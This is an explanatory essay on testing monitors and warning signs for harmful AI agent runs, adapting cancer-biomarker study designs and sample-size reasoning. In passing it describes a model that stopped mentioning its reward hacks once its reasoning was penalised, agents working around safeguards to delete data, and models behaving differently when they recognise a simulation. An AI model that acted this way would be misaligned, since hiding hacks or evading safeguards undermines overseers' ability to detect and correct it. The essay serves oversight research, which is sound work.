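Someone who has found a promising warning sign can test it on stored logs, try it on new runs without acting on it, or act on it and see whether harm falls. The table compares five test designs for an imaginary company whose agents do 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. The times are rough estimates.

| Design | Question it answers | Main cost | Time |
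|---|---|---|---|
| Nested case-control study in stored logs | Did the sign precede harm in past runs? | Judging old transcripts | Days to weeks, with no wait for new harms |
| Frozen predictor run silently on live traffic | Does the sign still work on new runs? | Finding the harms it missed | 10 days for 100 harms, plus review |
| Registered forecast | Can the team say in advance how common a harm will be? | Making the forecast and measuring the outcome | Several weeks around a release |
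| Staged rollout | Does harm fall as the alarm reaches more users? | Waiting between stages | Weeks to months |
| Randomized trial of acting on the alarm | Does the alarm prevent harm, and how much good work does it spoil? | Leaving some alarms unanswered | About 2 weeks, plus review |

The first design is a sensible place to start, because a sign that fails on old logs probably isn't worth testing on new runs.

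### Five phases of testing a cancer marker

Cancer researchers have a similar problem when a substance in the blood seems to indicate a tumor. *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues, 2001) divides the work into five phases, each generally giving stronger evidence than the one before. The last column adds an equivalent for AI agents.

| Phase | Cancer | AI agents |
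|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare tumors with healthy tissue to find candidate markers | Compare harmful and harmless transcripts to find candidate signs |
| 2 | Check that a practical test can recognize patients who already have cancer | Check that a monitor can recognize complete harmful runs |
| 3 | Test stored samples that people gave before their diagnosis | Score stored transcripts, cut before onset |
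| 4 | Screen people and examine those who test positive | Run the monitor on live traffic and review the runs it flags |
| 5 | Compare deaths with and without screening | Compare harm with and without the alarm |

METR's monitors, which had an AUROC of up to 0.96 on complete transcripts, reached the equivalent of phase 2 in the development of a cancer screening test. Phase 2 studies use patients who already have cancer, so a good result doesn't show that the test gives early warning.

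Pepe and colleagues illustrate phase 3 with PSA, a protein used to screen men for prostate cancer. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of men without cancer, PSA detected about 80% of cancers at diagnosis, 60% two years earlier and 40% four years earlier. Researchers could similarly report an agent monitor's sensitivity at the onset of misbehavior, 5 steps before and 20 steps before, all at the same false alarm rate.

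Many markers do badly in phase 3. *Ovarian cancer screening* describes a test of 35 of the most promising markers on samples stored during a large trial. The best one, CA125, detected 86% of cancers in samples taken in the six months before diagnosis. All 35 did worse on earlier samples, and a panel of 28 markers was no better than CA125 alone. Most agent monitors also do worse when given less of a run.

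### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a company checks n conversations and finds no harm. If the true rate of harmful conversations is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. After a million harmless conversations, the true rate could still be about 3 in a million.

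If a harm occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of one million conversations would contain 0.1 cases on average. The chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%.

Seeing a harm once may not be enough to recognize it as a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new behavior that appeared at least 10 times. They set their threshold at a rate of about 0.003%, or about 20 expected cases in their 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. The actual count varies by chance, but when 20 cases are expected, fewer than 10 occur only about 0.5% of the time. With 10 expected, fewer than 10 would occur about 46% of the time.

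| True rate of harm | Conversations for a 95% chance of at least one case | Conversations for an expected 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 200 million |

Twenty cases can show that a harm exists, but they are too few to evaluate a predictor. If a sign appears in 12 of 20 harmful runs, its sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. If it appears in 60 of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 50% to 70%.

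Developing a predictor takes even more cases. Bouwmeester and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 10 events for each candidate predictor, including candidates the researchers considered but dropped. By that rule, an analyst with 100 harmful runs can consider about 10 signs. An analyst who has a language model propose 500 signs would need 5,000 harmful runs, or a fresh set of cases to test the best one.

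A test also needs enough harmless runs to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. Suppose a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 harmless runs. Its actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If 1 run in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 60% of those, its positive predictive value could be anywhere from 3% to 11%. Scoring another 10,000 harmless runs would narrow this range, and a program can do that with little effort.

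### Stored logs, evaluated blind

In 2008, cancer researchers proposed PRoBE (prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation), a rigorous way to test markers on stored samples. It is a nested case-control study with extra protection against bias. Researchers collect samples from everyone in a group before anyone knows who will fall ill. Later they pick cases and controls at random from that group, and the laboratory analyzes the samples without knowing which came from cases.

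For agent logs, the steps could be as follows.

1. Choose the decision the predictor should inform, such as whether to pause a coding agent after its tenth step, and include every run of that kind from a set date.
2. Save each run's transcript, model version, settings and permissions as the run happens.
3. Write down the exact predictor, the moment of use, and the lowest sensitivity and highest false alarm rate that would be acceptable.
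4. Have people or a grading model judge which runs were harmful without seeing the predictor's scores.
5. Draw harmful and harmless runs at random, cut them at the tenth step, drop any in which the harm had already begun, and compute the scores without the outcomes.
6. Match scores to outcomes and weight the results to represent all the runs that were still harmless at the tenth step.

A company that has kept complete, timestamped logs has already done the second step and can begin the test today. If it didn't record something the predictor needs, it will have to start collecting it and wait.

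*Biomarkers to predict or measure steroid resistance in idiopathic nephrotic syndrome*, a review of tests for a kidney disease, calls reliance on case-control studies the biggest flaw in its field. It recommends applying PRoBE to a collection of samples from 742 patients. The hospitals collecting these samples process and freeze them all within two hours under the same protocol, so differences in handling can't be mistaken for differences between patients. Keeping full transcripts of incidents but only summaries of ordinary runs would create the same confusion in AI logs.

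Old data provide much stronger evidence when researchers write the analysis plan first. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* grades studies with a scheme by Simon, Paik and Hayes. An analysis of stored samples from an earlier trial counts as level II evidence if the researchers specified it in writing before running the laboratory tests, used a validated test and had enough representative samples. A second such study raises the evidence to level I, the highest. An unplanned analysis counts as level IV or V, even if it uses samples from a randomized trial.

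Stored samples also save time. According to *Group testing can improve the cost-efficiency of prospective-retrospective biomarker studies*, a fully prospective study can take so many years that the marker is obsolete by the end. AI models change much faster than cancer tests. Williams and colleagues studied four successive models in under a year, so if a predictor took a year to test, the model it was meant for could easily have been replaced by the end.

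An analyst can score the same logged transcripts many times and keep adjusting the predictor until it fits them. This is less of a risk with blood samples, because laboratory tests use them up. A company could prevent it by holding back some of its harmful runs and allowing each predictor a single test on them.

### A silent run on live traffic

A predictor that works on stored logs may fail on live traffic because users have changed or because some of its inputs arrive late. To check, the company freezes the code and the alarm threshold, has the program score every new run at the chosen step, and stores the scores where neither operators nor graders can see them. After a period fixed in advance, it judges the outcomes and compares them with the scores. Dutta and colleagues tested the sepsis alarm this way, hiding its scores from doctors.

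Finding the harms that the predictor missed is the hard part. Pepe and colleagues point out that doctors can't ethically perform surgical biopsies on people who test negative, so a screening study can't measure a test's sensitivity. Reading an unflagged transcript harms nobody, but reading enough of them to find what the predictor missed takes a lot of work.

Suppose the imaginary company runs its monitor silently for ten days. Of 100,000 runs, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 60 of those along with 999 harmless ones. Staff read all 1,059 flagged runs and a random 1,000 of the others. The 40 missed harmful runs are spread over about 99,000 unflagged runs, so the staff will probably find none. If they find none, the 3/n rule implies that the monitor could have missed as many as about 300 harmful runs, and its sensitivity could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

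A better approach is to have a separate grading model read every complete run and have people check what it flags. Recognizing harm in a complete run is much easier than predicting it, so the grader should find many of the harms the monitor missed. It won't find all of them, and the ones it misses will make the monitor's sensitivity look too high.

During a silent run, nobody also responds to the new alarm, even when it is right, so the company should leave its existing safeguards on. Any harms those safeguards prevent will be missing from the results.

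### Registered forecasts and staged rollouts

To register a forecast, a team files it publicly before seeing the outcome. The team also specifies what it will count, the grader, the period, the scoring rule and the simpler forecast to beat. Registration takes almost no work compared with measuring the outcome. Bouwmeester and colleagues note that registration isn't mandatory for prediction research in medicine, so readers usually can't tell whether researchers left out some outcomes they analyzed. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish their forecasts and the later checks in system cards.

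In a staged rollout, a company gives a new model or alarm to a small share of users, measures the results and then expands. It should decide beforehand what result would make it stop. The size of the first stage limits what the company can learn. If it expects 100 million conversations in the first month and starts with 1% of them, a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear. The company would then expand to all users, and the harm would occur about 10 times a month.

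If the company is rolling out an alarm in stages, comparing harm before and after each stage can mislead, because rates of misbehavior drift from week to week and a fall that would have happened anyway could be credited to the alarm. It is better to choose at random which teams get the alarm first, then compare them in the same week with the teams still waiting for it. With only a handful of teams, differences in their work could still hide the alarm's effect.

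### Testing an alarm that people act on

When people act on a monitor's correct warnings, the warnings can look wrong because the predicted harms don't happen. Suppose the company turns on its monitor for another ten days, and staff prevent 54 of the 60 harms it flags.

| | Silent | Staff act on alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs that ended in harm | 60 of 1,059 | 6 of 1,059 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 5.7% | 0.6% |
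| Harms that were flagged | 60 of 100 | 6 of 46 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 13% |

The monitor is no less accurate, but most of the outcomes that would have confirmed its warnings no longer occur. An analyst who saw only the second column might recommend turning the monitor off. If the company retrained the monitor on these logs, it could learn to treat its best warning signs as harmless.

A randomized trial avoids this problem and also measures whether responding to the alarm reduces harm. Each time the alarm goes off, a program randomly shows it to staff or hides it. Outcomes after hidden alarms show what happens without a response, and the difference in harm between the two groups shows how much the response prevented.

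The number of harms a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. Pepe and colleagues calculate that a screening trial needs 650 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in mortality. A similar calculation gives about 65 harms for a 50% reduction. In the example, 5.7% of flagged runs are harmful if nobody responds. If acting on the alarm halves this, the trial needs about 1,500 flagged runs to reach 65 harms, which the company would collect in about two weeks.

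Randomizing all runs, flagged or not, would be much less efficient. The alarm catches only 60% of harms, so halving the harms it catches would lower the total by 30%. Detecting that reduction would take about 250 harms, and staff would have to judge roughly 290,000 runs instead of 1,500.

Such trials are rare even in medicine. Of the 71 prediction studies that Bouwmeester and colleagues reviewed, only 3 measured what happened when people used a model. Two were randomized, and the third compared patients before and after the model's introduction. Bossuyt, Feng and colleagues say in *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers* that even markers that meet their accuracy targets need testing for their effect on patients.

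Hiding alarms may be acceptable when the harm is a misleading progress report that someone can correct the next day, but it is not when the harm is the loss of a hospital's records. For harm that serious, the company could compare two responses that both offer some protection, such as stopping the agent at once and having a person approve each further action. This would show which response works better, but not how much harm either prevents compared with doing nothing.

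### Accurate warnings that make results worse

Interrupting an agent can spoil a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether an agent would fail at its task. The model's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. Whenever the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times in a run.

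With the same predictor, these interventions had very different effects on two agents answering questions that require several steps of research. They cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while GLM-4.7's went from 70% to between 67% and 70%.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three quantities. The failure rate without interventions is p. The recovery rate r is the share of failing runs that interventions rescue, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful runs that they ruin. Then

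change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Interventions help only if p is greater than d / (r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those runs that intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. If r and d are equal, interventions help only when more than half of all runs would fail without them.

The researchers recommend estimating all three quantities on about 50 tasks before turning the alarm on. They tried this with a weaker agent on simulated household chores. The agent failed 89% of the time. With r at about 12% and d at about 56%, the threshold was 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. The failure rate was above the threshold, so interventions should raise the success rate by 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with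 the best-performing kind of warning.

The pilot correctly predicted the direction of the change but not its size. With the full set's lower success rate, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points, not 2.8. An agent that succeeds 11% of the time solves only 5 or 6 tasks in a 50-task pilot, too few to measure the disruption rate precisely.

The predictor's AUROC of 0.94 may also overstate its accuracy. Vasudev and colleagues pooled three agents and many tasks, so some of that score may come from recognizing hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, within a single task, early monitors are far less accurate than they need to be for stopping runs to save computing power. But Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would have added only 4 to 8 points, because the agents seldom recovered after a correction.

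Missing a harmful run and stopping a harmless one have very different consequences. In the imaginary company, staff who stop every flagged run prevent 54 harms and interrupt 999 harmless runs, or 18.5 for each harm prevented. Interrupting that many runs is worthwhile to prevent the deletion of a database, but not to prevent a false remark in a progress report. Asking the agent's user to confirm the next action would probably spoil fewer runs than stopping the agent, but users who see about 18 needless requests for every useful one may start approving them all.

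### A sign that training removes

Training a model not to show a warning sign can make the sign useless. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common during the run, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. Counting those words would have wrongly suggested that hacking had fallen.

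The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its hacks could therefore have caught at most 89% of them at first and 64% later. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, because this was one small run that wasn't part of any production model.

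Beigi and colleagues saw the opposite in their coding experiment, where the warning sign stayed high after the cheating had nearly stopped. In both cases, a change in training altered how the sign related to the behavior. A company should therefore keep its warning signs out of the training reward where it can, and retest them after any substantial change in training. Google cites its accidental run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

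### Harms too severe to wait for

All these designs except the first require new harms to occur, and stored logs are useful only if they contain harms. Some harms, such as an AI agent shutting down a power grid, are too severe to allow just to learn which signs precede them. Others may be too rare to test. At 10,000 runs a day, a harm with a rate of 1 in 10 million would occur about once every three years, and collecting 100 cases would take more than 270 years.

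A prospective test can study near misses, which are much more common than successful incidents. If safeguards block 49 of every 50 attempts to delete a company's data, then counting attempts gives 50 times as many cases. A sign that predicts attempts would be useful even if it couldn't predict which ones will succeed. But the successful attempts may be unusual, because they may involve agents that noticed the safeguard and worked around it. Those agents may also be better at avoiding the signs the monitor is designed to detect. Near-miss logs also omit the attempts that nobody notices.

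Milder harms can also stand in for severe ones in a test. A company could test whether its monitor predicts that an agent will read files without permission, and hope that it would also predict an agent stealing them. This can go wrong, as it can in cancer screening, where a test may have an excellent detection rate without saving any lives. Pepe and colleagues warn that many of the tumors a test finds may never have caused trouble, or that doctors may not be able to treat them any better for having found them early.

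Combining mild and severe harms into one outcome doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide a failure to detect the severe ones. Fourteen of the 71 studies that Bouwmeester and colleagues reviewed predicted a combined outcome, which they say is a problem if a predictor raises the risk of one component and lowers the risk of another. If a company has 95 minor violations and 5 serious ones, and its monitor flags 70 of the minor ones and none of the serious ones, the combined sensitivity is 70%. Reporting each level of severity separately would reveal the failure, although with only 5 serious cases, the true sensitivity to serious violations could still be as high as about 50%.

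The third reply is to produce the severe behavior where it can't do damage, as AISI did when it re-ran the attack on a software project with simulated responses. Researchers can repeat a simulation as often as they like, measure the sign before the behavior occurs, and assign conditions at random. This is probably the best source of severe cases. However, a model may behave differently if it recognizes the simulation, and the researchers have to guess what a severe incident would look like.

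To estimate how much harm an alarm would prevent, a company has to multiply three numbers: how often the dangerous situation arises in real use, the share of those situations in which the agent causes harm, and the share of those harmful cases that the alarm would stop. The company can't get the first number from a simulation. If each estimate could be off by a factor of 3, the product could be off by a factor of 27. Cancer researchers combine evidence in a similar way when they model the effects of screening before a large trial. Pepe and colleagues call this "phase 4.5" and consider it useful for planning, but they say that only a randomized trial can settle whether screening works.
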